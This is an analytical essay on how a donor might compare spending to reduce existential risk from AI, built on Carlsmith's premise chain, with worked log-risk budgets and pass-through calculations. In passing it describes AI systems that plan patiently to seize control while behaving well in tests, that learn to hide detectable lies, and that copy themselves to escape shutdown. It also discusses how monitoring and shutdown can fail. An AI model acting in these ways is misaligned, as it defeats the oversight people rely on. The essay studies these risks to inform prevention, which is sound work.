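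The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) mapped arguments about AI risk by hand. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tries to get language models to do much of that work. His system first extracts a document's claims and the links between them. It then adds probabilities to produce a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that directly influence it. Carlsmith's argument is one of his two main test cases.

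To get a human baseline, Meyer asked two people to do the extraction by hand, separately, on a paper about how present-day AI might contribute to existential risk. They agreed almost perfectly on the main events and their connections. But their probabilities for the same relationship differed by up to 30 percentage points, partly because a phrase such as "may intensify" fits a wide range of probabilities. Each person took four to six hours, while the software took under two minutes, a speed that would help anyone comparing dozens of arguments. But a 30-point gap is larger than the effect the donor could expect from most projects, so she would have to ask authors for their numbers instead of inferring them from the text.

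Meyer also explains how such a network could show the effect of a policy. He uses the do-calculus, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's rules for distinguishing between observing a variable and setting it. If the donor saw companies deploying very few misaligned systems, she might infer that alignment had turned out to be easy. But she couldn't infer this if a law had stopped them from deploying such systems. A model of the law should therefore change the probability of deployment but not the probabilities of the variables that come before it.

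Meyer's example is a rule that developers must obtain a safety certificate before deployment. He starts with a 70% chance that a misaligned system gets deployed, a figure he attributes to Carlsmith. Based on similar rules in other fields, he suggests that certification might be 80–90% effective, and he lowers the chance of deployment to 10–20%. The risk of existential catastrophe then falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. The 1.2% is better treated as an illustration than as a finding, because Meyer introduces the example as a way the policy "might be evaluated" and lists the policy-modelling features as ones an ideal implementation would support.

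The example's numbers also have problems. None of Carlsmith's six figures is 70%. The nearest is the 65% for the fourth premise, which covers both the deployment of a misaligned system and the great harm that follows. A rule that was 80–90% effective would leave 10–20% of the original 70%, which is 7–14%. Meyer's range of 10–20% seems to treat the fraction of the risk that remains as the new probability. With this corrected and everything else held fixed, the total would fall to between 0.5% and 1%.

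The network adds very little to this result. Meyer assumes a cut of roughly three quarters at one step, and the total falls by roughly three quarters, as it would in any chain. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that certification would work as well for AI as similar rules do elsewhere. He doesn't include the cost of running the scheme or of persuading a legislature to adopt it.

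A network would be more useful for an action that affects several events at once, or for testing the same action against different experts' models. Meyer suggests both. If a policy lowered the risk in Carlsmith's model and raised it in someone else's, the donor would know she had to settle that disagreement before spending anything.

### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues ask instead how humanity might survive. They begin with an argument that has only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each of their "survival stories" describes a way for one of these premises to fail. The table's comparison with Carlsmith's chain is approximate.

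| Survival story | How humanity survives | Nearest of Carlsmith's premises | What the story calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science proves too hard | 1 | Work on smaller harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | 1 and 2 | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | The systems' goals give them no reason to destroy people | 3 | Alignment research and good treatment of AI systems |
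| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | 4 and 5 | Tools for monitoring and shutdown |

The stories already answer the donor's first question, since each describes a way for a premise to be false. They also suggest actions that she might not think of from Carlsmith's wording. The alignment story could hold even if AI systems were indifferent to people, as long as they had no reason to get rid of them. Cappelen and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the reasons for conflict as well as improving the technology. They suggest giving AI systems rights and investing in the space industry so that humans and AI systems have more resources to share.

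They doubt that indifference would last, however. A company whose system left Earth and harmed nobody would have nothing to sell, so it would try again to build one it could exploit. When an action would make a premise false, the donor should ask whether anyone would have a reason to make that premise true again.

The most provocative recommendation is "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident or a near miss into a ban on dangerous research. In one of the authors' scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody restrains further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The authors conclude that preventing accidents can have a hidden downside, because it may make a ban less likely. They think this also gives some reason to prefer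 liability after an accident over licences beforehand.

This is hard to act on. Cappelen and colleagues admit that nobody can easily estimate how likely a given accident is to produce a ban. They also note that some technologies stay legal despite enormous harm. Cars, for example, kill more than a million people a year. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want more effort on the step from an accident to an effective policy. The donor could fund that, for example by paying for draft legislation now, without giving up any work on prevention.

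Multiplying the conditional chances that each of the four stories fails also gives an estimate of the risk. If each story has a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. The paper also describes an "alignment fan", who gives the stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chances of succeeding, in the order of the table, for a risk of 21.6%.

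"AI Survival Stories" says that the best strategy depends on which stories are most likely and how much people can change their likelihood. The second matters far more to a donor. A donor who gives technical plateau a 90% chance has no reason to spend money on it if nobody can change how difficult the science is.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss the downsides of strategies without quantifying them. They weigh the benefits of preventing an accident against a lower chance of a ban, and they remark that perfect oversight probably wouldn't be cheap. In a footnote, they say that the probability of doom given a strategy may be a better number for choosing among strategies. The donor wants that probability, but they don't estimate it for any of the strategies they recommend.

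Their time frame also affects the comparison. They ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's chain stops at 2070. Much of their pessimism about oversight comes from small risks adding up. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one fatal failure is about 4% over 44 years and about 63% over a thousand. A monitoring programme might therefore look excellent as a way to get through the next few decades but poor if it has to work forever. The donor can focus on those decades if she thinks that people who get through them will find something better.

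The list of stories may also be incomplete. The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that humanity might survive among many superhuman AI systems because the aligned ones restrained the others. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth story. They also agreed with him that leaving out stories makes their estimate an upper bound on the risk, though they doubt that it is much too high. Carlsmith's product, by contrast, is a lower bound. If a story is missing, the donor may also miss actions that could make it more likely. Without the fifth story, for example, she might have overlooked scalable oversight, the attempt to use weaker AI systems to control stronger ones.

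### The Checkpoints for Intervention argument

Some writers see so many opportunities to act as a reason not to worry. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, argues that a superintelligence would have a reason to preserve people because it would need them to supply its energy and computer chips. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, and humanity would have many chances to change course before building one. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of a doomsday computer is "don't build one."

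Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning behind such remarks as the Checkpoints for Intervention argument. Its first premise is that a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints. The second lists five of them:

- building the system at all
- giving up control of the resources it needs
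- fully automating the economy
- giving it access to weapons of mass destruction
- failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat

The third premise is that people who reach a checkpoint have a chance to intervene. The conclusion is that humans can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that human decisions matter, but they doubt that the last four checkpoints would work. All four come after somebody has built a superintelligence, which by definition greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, including planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets and hack into weapons systems. It could also copy itself to many places before anyone tried to turn it off, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would do serious damage.

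Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop. Developers may not recognise the danger, because they don't fully understand how their systems work and new abilities can appear without warning. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and no leading AI company joined it. Swoboda and colleagues infer from this that companies are unlikely to act responsibly when the stakes are higher.

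That inference goes too far. The companies refused an outside request before there had been any disaster, and a serious accident might change their minds, which is what the accident route to a ban relies on. The objection to the later checkpoints is also weaker against Carlsmith's chain than against the original argument. His APS systems need not be superintelligent, and he allows for many separate failures that people might contain. A shutdown plan that would be useless against a superintelligence could still work in some of these cases.

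A more basic problem with the argument is that an opportunity to intervene lowers the risk only if somebody might take it. If people had an independent 50% chance of stopping the threat at each of five checkpoints, it would get past all of them about 3% of the time. With a 10% chance at each, it would do so 59% of the time. The chances may also not be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people never recognise the danger and so miss every checkpoint, but if they do recognise it, they have an independent 50% chance of stopping it at each one. The risk is then about 52%. A donor would do better to help people recognise the danger than to pay for a sixth checkpoint, which would lower the risk by less than one percentage point.

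Carlsmith's 5% already accounts for people intervening, so lowering it further for that reason would count intervention twice. He gives the fifth premise 40%, which means he thinks that after a trillion dollars of damage, people are more likely than not to keep AI systems from taking over.

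## Estimating what a cut costs at each premise

The donor has listed actions and the premises each would make less likely, but she also needs their costs to compare them. Measuring the fractional cut per million dollars overrates small projects relative to large ones. Suppose one project would halve the probability of the disempowerment premise for $50 million, and another would cut the probability of the alignment difficulty premise by 10% for $10 million. Both come to 1% per million. But five projects like the second would also cost $50 million and would together cut the risk by only 41%, because each would remove a tenth of what the previous ones had left.

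Logarithms correct for this by turning multiplication into addition. The total risk R is the product of the six probabilities, so

ln R = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄ + ln p₅ + ln p₆.

A project that cuts any premise by a fraction f lowers ln R by −ln(1 − f). Halving a premise lowers it by 0.693, and a 10% cut lowers it by 0.105. If the first project costs $50 million and the second costs $10 million, they lower ln R by 0.0139 and 0.0105 per million dollars, so the first is about a third better. Reductions in ln R add across premises, so cuts of 10% and 20% at two different premises lower it by 0.33 in all, which is a 28% cut in R.

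The quantity to compare is therefore how much the logarithm of a premise's probability falls per extra unit of cost. For small cuts, this is almost the same as the fractional fall in the probability, so a value of 0.001 per million dollars means that the next million would cut the probability by about 0.1% of its current value.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg put the same idea more simply in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They advise asking which probability people can halve the most times. Each halving lowers the probability's natural logarithm by 0.693, so counting halvings also measures the fall in the logarithm.

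### What the next million buys

The donor needs to know the effect of the next million dollars, which can differ greatly from the average effect of past spending. Suppose $500 million of alignment research had lowered the probability of the third premise from 50% to 40%, an average fall of 0.00045 in its natural log per million dollars. If funders paid for the best ideas first, the next million will buy a smaller reduction. If most of the money went on training researchers who are only now ready to work, the next million may buy a larger one.

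Cotton-Barratt (2016) compared this to gold mining in a talk about how to do the most good. The first people to reach a new seam pick nuggets off the ground. Those who come later need shovels and then heavy machinery, and they get less gold for the same work. He thought something similar had happened in global health, where mass vaccination was probably the best thing to fund until the Gates Foundation paid for much of it, leaving less cost-effective options.

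In the same talk he gave a precise version of a framework that effective altruists use to compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. He prefers to call the last of these "uncrowdedness", because people sometimes call a problem neglected when they mean that it deserves more money. The value of one more unit of work on a problem is the product of three things:

- the value of solving another 1% of the problem
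- the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in work would solve
- the percentage by which one more unit would increase the total work

In Carlsmith's chain, importance is the same for every premise, because a 1% relative cut in any premise's probability cuts R by 1%. The comparison therefore depends on tractability (the fractional cut that a 1% increase in effort would produce) divided by the effort already going into that premise.

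### An invented budget

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people already spend $200 million on alignment research and $50 million on rules for deploying AI systems. Spending another $x million on alignment multiplies the total risk by (1 + x/200)^−0.10. Spending another $y million on deployment rules multiplies it by (1 + y/50)^−0.05.

The exponents measure tractability. A 1% increase in spending cuts the risk by about 0.10% for alignment and 0.05% for deployment rules, so alignment is twice as tractable. But alignment already receives four times as much spending. The next million lowers ln R by 0.10/200, or 0.0005, if spent on alignment, and by 0.05/50, or 0.001, if spent on deployment rules, so it achieves twice as much there.

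That advantage shrinks as spending on deployment rules grows. After the first $50 million, the next million buys 0.05/100, or 0.0005, the same as the next million spent on alignment. From then on, the best plan is to split each extra dollar, with two thirds going to alignment and one third to deployment rules, which keeps their marginal returns equal.

| Extra budget | To deployment rules | To alignment | Cut in total risk |
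|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $0 | 0.9% |
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | 3.4% |
| $100 million | $67 million | $33 million | 5.6% |
| $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | 9.1% |
| $500 million | $200 million | $300 million | 15.8% |

With $200 million, an even split cuts the risk by 9.1%, compared with 7.7% if everything goes to deployment rules and 6.7% if everything goes to alignment. Which of the two deserves priority differs between the top and bottom of the table. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with two seams of gold, a small one that is easy to dig and a large one that is harder. The first person should go to the small seam and the next ten to the large one.

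The donor has only $10 million, so on these numbers she should spend all of it on deployment rules. That would avert 4.7 of the 514 catastrophes in Carlsmith's 10,000 futures, compared with 2.5 if she spent it on alignment. But if she learned that a government was about to put $50 million into the same rules, deployment rules and alignment would be equally good places to start. A government's success doesn't by itself change the ranking of premises, but its spending can use up the cheapest cuts at one premise and give her a reason to look at others.

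The formulas assume that each doubling of spending buys the same fractional cut, 6.7% for alignment and 3.4% for deployment rules. In a series of posts on prioritising research, Cotton-Barratt argues that returns often follow a similar pattern in fields that contain many separate problems, including research and lobbying for related laws. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while the resources used to develop them have grown exponentially. He uses the same pattern to explain why the cost of making a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time output doubles.

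He expects the pattern not to hold at the start of a field, when returns may be higher, or at the end, when they may be lower. Rules for advanced AI are a new subject, so extra money spent on them might stay worthwhile for longer than the example implies.

### When money pays only past a threshold

Some projects achieve nothing until they are complete. A bill that falls two votes short doesn't change what any company has to do, and a shutdown system that covers nine of ten data centres may not stop an AI that can run in the tenth.

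Suppose a shutdown system and a licensing law would each cost $60 million and cut the probability of a different premise by 20%, with no benefit from spending less. A foundation that divides $100 million equally between them achieves nothing. If it completes one, it cuts the risk by 20% and has $40 million left for work that brings some benefit at any level of funding. Completing both would cost $120 million and cut the risk by 36%. The foundation should compare whole projects rather than the effect of the next million, because every million except the last appears to have no effect. Each project lowers ln R by 0.223, or about 0.0037 per million dollars.

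The donor can't pay for either project alone, but she could offer her $10 million on the condition that others fund the rest. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a grantmaking platform, describes such an offer. The philanthropist Jaan Tallinn would give $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding scheme, if other funders gave $10 million too.

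Often nobody knows where the threshold is. Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that people solve completely once they have spent an amount D, and not at all before then. If D lies somewhere between x and y, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it, the chance of success by the time they have spent z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose the threshold D is between $10 million and $1 billion. Spending $100 million gives a 50% chance of success, and each further doubling adds 15 percentage points, up to $1 billion. The chance of success rises smoothly with spending even though the problem is all or nothing, so an unknown threshold is a much weaker reason to concentrate money than a known one.

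If people have already spent $100 million without success, D must be higher than that, and another $10 million has a 4.1% chance of being enough. Before the work began, the chance that that same $10 million would bring success was half as high. If solving the problem would halve a premise's probability, a donor who gives the $10 million now could expect it to cut that probability by about 2%.

This calculation works only if people recognise success. They would certainly notice a new law, but they might not notice that an alignment method had worked, or they might believe it had when the system was only behaving well in tests. The formula also fails if a project has a large fixed cost that must be met before the uncertain part can begin. If a licensing agency needs $60 million of routine work before it can license anything, $50 million will achieve nothing, however easy the rest turns out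 to be.

### Why the price may depend on the probability

Halving the probability of any premise reduces the risk of catastrophe by the same amount, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. They use the example of a large asteroid. People might deflect it or store enough food to survive the impact. But if it causes a catastrophe, that catastrophe will almost certainly be global, and there may be little anyone can do to contain it.

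Suppose a certain amount of effort would halve the odds of any premise being true. At 95%, the odds are 19 to 1, and halving them only lowers the probability to 90.5%, a fractional cut of less than 5%. The same effort would take a premise from 40% to 25%, a cut of 37.5%, or from 5% to about 2.6%, a cut of nearly half. In this simple model, a given fractional cut takes a great deal of effort at Carlsmith's sixth premise, and less as the starting probability falls.

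Real premises may not behave like this. A premise may be unlikely because people will already have taken the easy precautions against it. The superforecasters gave disempowerment 5%. If they expected governments to react strongly to a trillion dollars of damage, the remaining cases are those in which a strong reaction fails, and these could be the hardest to prevent. Carlsmith's 40% could include many more cases that ordinary preparation might prevent. A donor who switches from Carlsmith's figure to the superforecasters' should therefore also ask for new cost estimates.

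### Dividing effort between layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply their halving rule to human extinction from any cause. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive and recover from a global one. A risk gets past prevention with probability c, past response with conditional probability g, and past resilience with conditional probability e, so the probability of extinction is c × g × e.

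This premise chain has fewer steps than Carlsmith's and ends only in extinction. The paper mainly advises spending significant amounts on all three layers, again because of diminishing returns. For asteroids, however, it suggests leaving out response and dividing the money between the other two layers.

Spreading money tends to be best "if and only if we can spend relatively much in total". In the invented budget, anyone with less than $50 million should spend it all in one place. The paper's advice is also about how humanity as a whole should divide its effort, and the donor's $10 million is a small part of that effort. If the world underfunds response, she can help correct the balance by giving the full $10 million to response.

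Cuts at the disempowerment premise could be expensive because, as the paper notes, an intelligent adversary can anticipate people's plans, while most hazards don't react to them. A remote shelter that might protect its occupants from a pandemic would offer less protection from an AI system that was looking for shelters.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't estimate what it costs to halve the probability at any layer. They suggest that later work could assume formulas for how spending changes each probability, as the invented budget does for two kinds of spending. The answer would then depend on the formulas, so a donor using this approach would need evidence for them.

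### Costs other than money

The work a grant funds also takes time. If an alignment programme needs eight years and developers deploy APS systems in five, the programme can't prevent anything those systems do in their first three years. Cotton-Barratt adds that if researchers don't do a piece of work now, somebody will probably do it later. A grant that brings a result forward from 2034 to 2031 should therefore get credit only for the harm prevented by having the result three years earlier.

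Other people may bear most of the cost of an action. Suppose a donor could spend $20 million on a campaign for a testing law or $100 million on a research programme, and either would cut the probability of the premise it targets by 10%. The law would cost her a fifth as much as the research. But if it also delayed useful products and cost their customers $2 billion in lost benefits, its full cost would be about twenty times that of the research. The lost benefits could be even larger for a policy that slowed AI development as a whole. The donor therefore has to decide whose costs to count before she ranks the options.

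Political effort is harder to price in dollars. A legislature may pass only one major AI law in several years, and a failed bill can make the next one harder to pass. If the donor and her allies have enough support for only one bill, they should choose the one that would cut the risk most, even if another would cut slightly more risk per dollar of campaign money.

An action can also create new risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of traffic restrictions in a pandemic, which might slow the disease but also delay research on a treatment. If the action raises the probability of another premise in the chain, the donor can subtract the resulting rise in ln R from the fall. A risk outside the chain needs a separate estimate. For example, cutting Carlsmith's 5.14% by a fiftieth removes about 0.1 percentage points. If the same action gives a government new surveillance powers, which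 add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an equally bad and permanent dictatorship, the action has no overall benefit.

### What figures on staff and funding can show

Spending on AI safety is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy when Carlsmith worked there, is by far the largest funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

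Manifund also expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy in 2026. The expected figures in its main table add up to about $1.85 billion. That total is rough because some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another, and several entries are guesses. For instance, by the start of November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience, the programme that includes its safety work.

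Counts of people are even rougher. About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. Both numbers come from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and a good deal of guesswork, and they leave out people who spend only part of their time on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people working on safety at AI companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

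The donor needs to know how crowded and how tractable each kind of work is, and these figures give some idea of the crowding. By headcount, technical work is only 1.2 times as crowded as governance, so it offers the cheaper cuts if it is more than 1.2 times as tractable, and governance does if it is less tractable than that. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on tractability, and a headcount provides no evidence about that.

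Even the crowdedness estimate doesn't fit Carlsmith's premises well. A governance researcher might work on controls on computer chips, rules for deployment or plans for recovery, which belong to three different premises. Some technical researchers build monitoring tools that matter more for the fourth premise than for the third. Funders don't sort their grants by premise either, so nobody can tell from their reports how much is already spent on each premise.

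Estimates of crowdedness also go out of date. In the invented budget, tripling the $200 million already going to alignment would reduce what the next million buys by two thirds. Coefficient Giving's commitments have roughly tripled in one year. The number of technical safety staff had been growing by only about a fifth each year, so some of the new money may go to paying the same researchers more.

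Other fields can measure tractability from results. Cotton-Barratt describes how this might work in medicine. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds six months of healthy life every decade, each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months. AI safety has no such measure because nobody can observe whether the probability of disempowerment fell after a large grant.

Analysts of other extinction risks have still produced explicit estimates by assuming how much an action would achieve. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated that reducing the risk of extinction from bioweapons would cost between ten cents and tens of dollars per year of life saved, if future lives count. The top of that range is at least a hundred times the bottom. The estimate was enough to show that the work could compare well with ordinary health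 spending, but the range would be far too wide for choosing between two similar projects.

The think tank Rethink Priorities asked for expert opinion instead. Its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, went to 229 people whom the think tank believed to be knowledgeable about the subject. Rethink Priorities defines an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention, which is close to the level at which the donor is choosing. It shares a summary of the results with readers who request access and wants the summary to help people decide how much to focus on each goal.

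An expert might favour a licensing regime because it would do a lot of good if it existed, because it would be easy to bring about, or because too few people are working on it. Their support alone therefore doesn't show what the regime would cost to achieve. To estimate what the next million dollars could buy, we would need the expert to judge all three together.

The donor could ask for that judgement directly by describing a $10 million project to several advisers and asking how likely it is to prevent the premise in cases where the premise would otherwise come true. Suppose their answers range from 0.2% to 2% for a deployment project and from 0.1% to 1% for an alignment project. These ranges overlap too much to rank the two. But if every adviser put a third project below 0.05%, she could drop it, because even its highest estimate would be below the lowest estimates for the other two.

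## Checking whether a cut at one premise lowers the total as much

An adviser might tell the donor that a project would halve the probability of the alignment difficulty premise, which is one of six. The total risk would also halve only if the other five probabilities stayed the same and no catastrophe could happen without that premise. Pass-through is the fractional cut in the total risk divided by the fractional cut in the premise's probability, so a project that halves the premise's probability but lowers the total risk by only a quarter has a pass-through of 50%.

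### Mild and severe cases

Carlsmith gives alignment difficulty 40%, and his figures for the next three premises multiply to 24.7%, which is an average over futures that may differ greatly. Suppose the 40% consists of 20 percentage points of mild misalignment, where systems take money or computing power when it is easy, and 20 points of severe misalignment, where they plan patiently to take control. Suppose also that catastrophe follows in 9.4% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones. These numbers are invented, but the two rates average 24.7%, so the example fits all of Carlsmith's figures.

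Among 10,000 possible futures, 1,040 are then mild cases and 1,040 are severe cases. Catastrophe follows in 98 of the mild cases and 416 of the severe ones. Each project in the table halves the probability of the premise, from 40% to 20%.

| What the project removes | Catastrophes left, out of 514 | Total risk | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind | 257 | 2.6% | 50% |
| Every mild case | 416 | 4.2% | 19% |
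| Every severe case | 98 | 1.0% | 81% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises still gives the right total, but removing only one kind of case changes the later probabilities. For example, high-impact failures might follow in 45% of mild cases and 85% of severe ones, and those failures might grow into disempowerment 22% and 49.5% of the time, respectively. If mild and severe cases are equally common, these figures reproduce Carlsmith's 65% and 40%. Removing the mild cases raises the fourth premise to 85% and the fifth to 49.5%, so a donor who kept using the old figures would wrongly think the project had halved the risk.

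In general, if a project removes a share f of a premise's probability, and catastrophe would have followed with probability r in the removed cases and q on average, then the total risk falls by

f × r/q.

The pass-through is r/q, which is 38% for the mild cases and 162% for the severe ones. It equals 100% only when the cases the project removes are as dangerous, on average, as the ones it leaves.

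Projects may be more likely to remove the milder cases, because a system that grabs resources clumsily gives itself away, while one that is planning to take control has a motive to behave well until it can succeed. If a test caught 90% of mild cases and 10% of severe ones, it would halve the premise's probability but cut the total by only 25%. Training can have the same weakness. Carlsmith notes that penalizing a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. On the figures above, preventing one severe case is worth as much as preventing about four mild ones, so a project aimed at severe cases could cost four times as much per case and still be better value.

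The same thing can happen at the fourth premise. Of Carlsmith's 10,000 futures, 1,352 include a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI. People regain control in 811 of these and lose it for good in 541. A project that prevented 400 of the recoverable disasters would cut the fourth premise's probability by 30% and would be well worth having in itself, but it wouldn't prevent any takeovers.

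Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, disputes that there would be that many recoverable disasters. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* contains his review of Carlsmith's report, along with Carlsmith's replies. Soares thinks that few AI systems will be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, and he gives the fifth premise 95%. Carlsmith replied that he had some sympathy with this and had been considering revising his own figure to reflect a closer connection between high-impact failures and takeovers. At 95%, only one high-impact failure in twenty would be recoverable. A project that prevented failures of any kind would then mostly be preventing takeovers, so its pass-through could hardly be low.

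### When people respond to the improvement

A project can also change the later premises by changing what people do. Carlsmith remarks that if planes crashed often, few people would die in crashes, because few would fly. Conversely, AI systems may do more harm as they come to look safer, because more people would use them.

If 100 deployed systems each have an independent 1% chance of causing a high-impact failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Better alignment methods that halve each system's chance would lower that to 39% if nothing else changed. But if companies respond by deploying 200 systems, it is 63% again, and with 300 it is 78%.

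Something like this may already be happening on a small scale. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic judged it to be the best-aligned model it had released, but also more capable than any earlier one and used more autonomously. The company thought this model probably carried the greatest alignment-related risk so far. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, an analogy discussed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A careful expert can put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because clients will follow the expert up mountains they wouldn't otherwise attempt. This is one company's judgement of one model, and it doesn't separate the effect of greater trust from that of greater ability, which would make the model's failures more dangerous even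 if nobody trusted it more.

Preventing small failures can also remove warnings, and this downside motivates the proposal for accident leveraging. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for early failures in systems still weak enough to correct. Suppose a project cuts the probability of the fourth premise by 20%, but governments that have seen fewer failures prepare less, so the probability of the fifth rises from 40% to 48%. The total then falls by only 4%, because 0.8 × 1.2 is 0.96. If the fifth rose to 50%, the total would not fall at all.

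Soares doubts that warnings do much good. He argues that the coronavirus was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, yet he doesn't expect the world to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though that research has few defenders and dubious benefits. AI, by contrast, has enormous commercial interests behind it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought an AI system that killed 50 million people before anyone regained control could lead to bans on research and even threats of war against countries that kept building large computing clusters. Soares accepted that such an event might be enough, but he expects it not to happen, again because so few systems would be capable of that much harm and no more.

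If Soares is right, the warning lost by preventing a small failure has almost no value. If Carlsmith is right, the warning matters, but the donor can keep most of its value by choosing how to prevent failures. A team that provokes power-seeking in a sealed laboratory and publishes what it finds prevents the damage and still gives the warning, while a company that quietly fixes the behaviour prevents the damage without warning anyone.

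### Causes that several premises share

Some projects have a pass-through well above 100% because they act on something several premises share. Competition is the clearest example. Carlsmith describes how a developer who fears losing a lead may spend less time on safety, which pushes rivals to take more risks and puts further pressure on the first developer. This strengthens the incentives to build APS systems and makes unsafe ones more tempting to deploy. It also hampers recovery, because people who use slower but safer AI systems to contain dangerous ones will be at a disadvantage. An agreement that eased the race and cut each of the premises from the second to the fifth by 10% would lower the total by 34%, but an adviser who looked at only one of those premises would see only the 10% cut.

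Carlsmith's list doesn't include shared causes like this. Soares raised them when discussing the multiple-stage fallacy, since a cause that brings about the early stages probably makes the later ones more likely too. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested that a very fast rise in AI capabilities and the world's general incompetence at handling such problems could be two such causes. He was less sure that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with when APS systems arrive or how well people respond to them. He thought a good version of the argument would make any shared cause a separate premise, so that people could assign it a probability.

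A donor could target a cause that several premises share, such as incompetent government. Suppose governments are competent in half of the futures that meet the first three premises. The earlier mild and severe figures can now stand for the chance of catastrophe in those futures, 9.4% where governments are competent and 40% where they are not. A programme that made half of the incompetent governments competent would cut the total by 31%. It would lower the probability of the fourth premise by about 15% and that of the fifth by about 18%, so an adviser who considered only one of these premises would report about half of the benefit.

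### Catastrophes that happen without the premise

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against drawing conclusions about the overall risk too quickly from one route. Blocking an essential step lowers the risk from the route that needs it, but assessing the overall risk also requires looking at the other routes and the weaknesses they share.

The percentage point or two that Carlsmith would add to his estimate is for power-seeking catastrophes that fail to meet all six premises, including those caused by systems that gain influence without anyone releasing them. Taking the middle of his range, the total risk is 5.14% plus 1.5%, or 6.64%. If none of the extra risk depends on the premise that a project halves, the project removes 2.57 points out of 6.64, which is a cut of 39% and not 50%. With R for the risk inside the chain and O for the risk outside it,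 a fractional cut f at a premise lowers the total by

f × R/(R + O).

This formula gives the same answer for every premise, so it makes AI risk look harder to reduce without changing the donor's ranking. But the outside routes probably skip some premises and depend on others. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says that almost any story of this kind includes his last three premises, which are great damage, disempowerment and a resulting catastrophe. The routes his premises miss are mainly those in which strong incentives are missing, or in which alignment is easy but people fail at it anyway. If the 1.5 points divide evenly between these two, halving the probability of either the second or the third premise cuts the total by 44%, while halving that of the fifth still cuts it by 50%.

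That gives later premises a small advantage, which could disappear if the donor also cares about catastrophes that don't begin with AI systems seeking power. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI, people lose the ability to influence what happens, and eventually they can't take the decisions back. This could happen without a disaster along the way, so it could skip Carlsmith's fourth premise. Carlsmith covers only scenarios that centre on misaligned power-seeking, and Sienicki and Sienicki decline to put a number on the risk, so the donor would have to supply her own value for O.

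### Where the averted cases go

When a project makes a premise false, the futures it affects may still have other dangers. Carlsmith's numbers allow a rough calculation for the second premise, strong incentives.

In his three-premise version, Carlsmith gives alignment difficulty 35% instead of 40%, because that version doesn't assume strong incentives. Without them, he explains, an unsafe system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. He gives strong incentives an 80% chance, so those cases contribute 32 of the 35 points (80% of 40%). The other three points must come from the 20% of cases with weak incentives, which makes alignment difficulty 15% in those cases. If the later premises keep their usual probabilities, catastrophe follows in 3.7% of futures where APS systems are feasible but incentives are weak, compared with 9.9% where incentives are strong.

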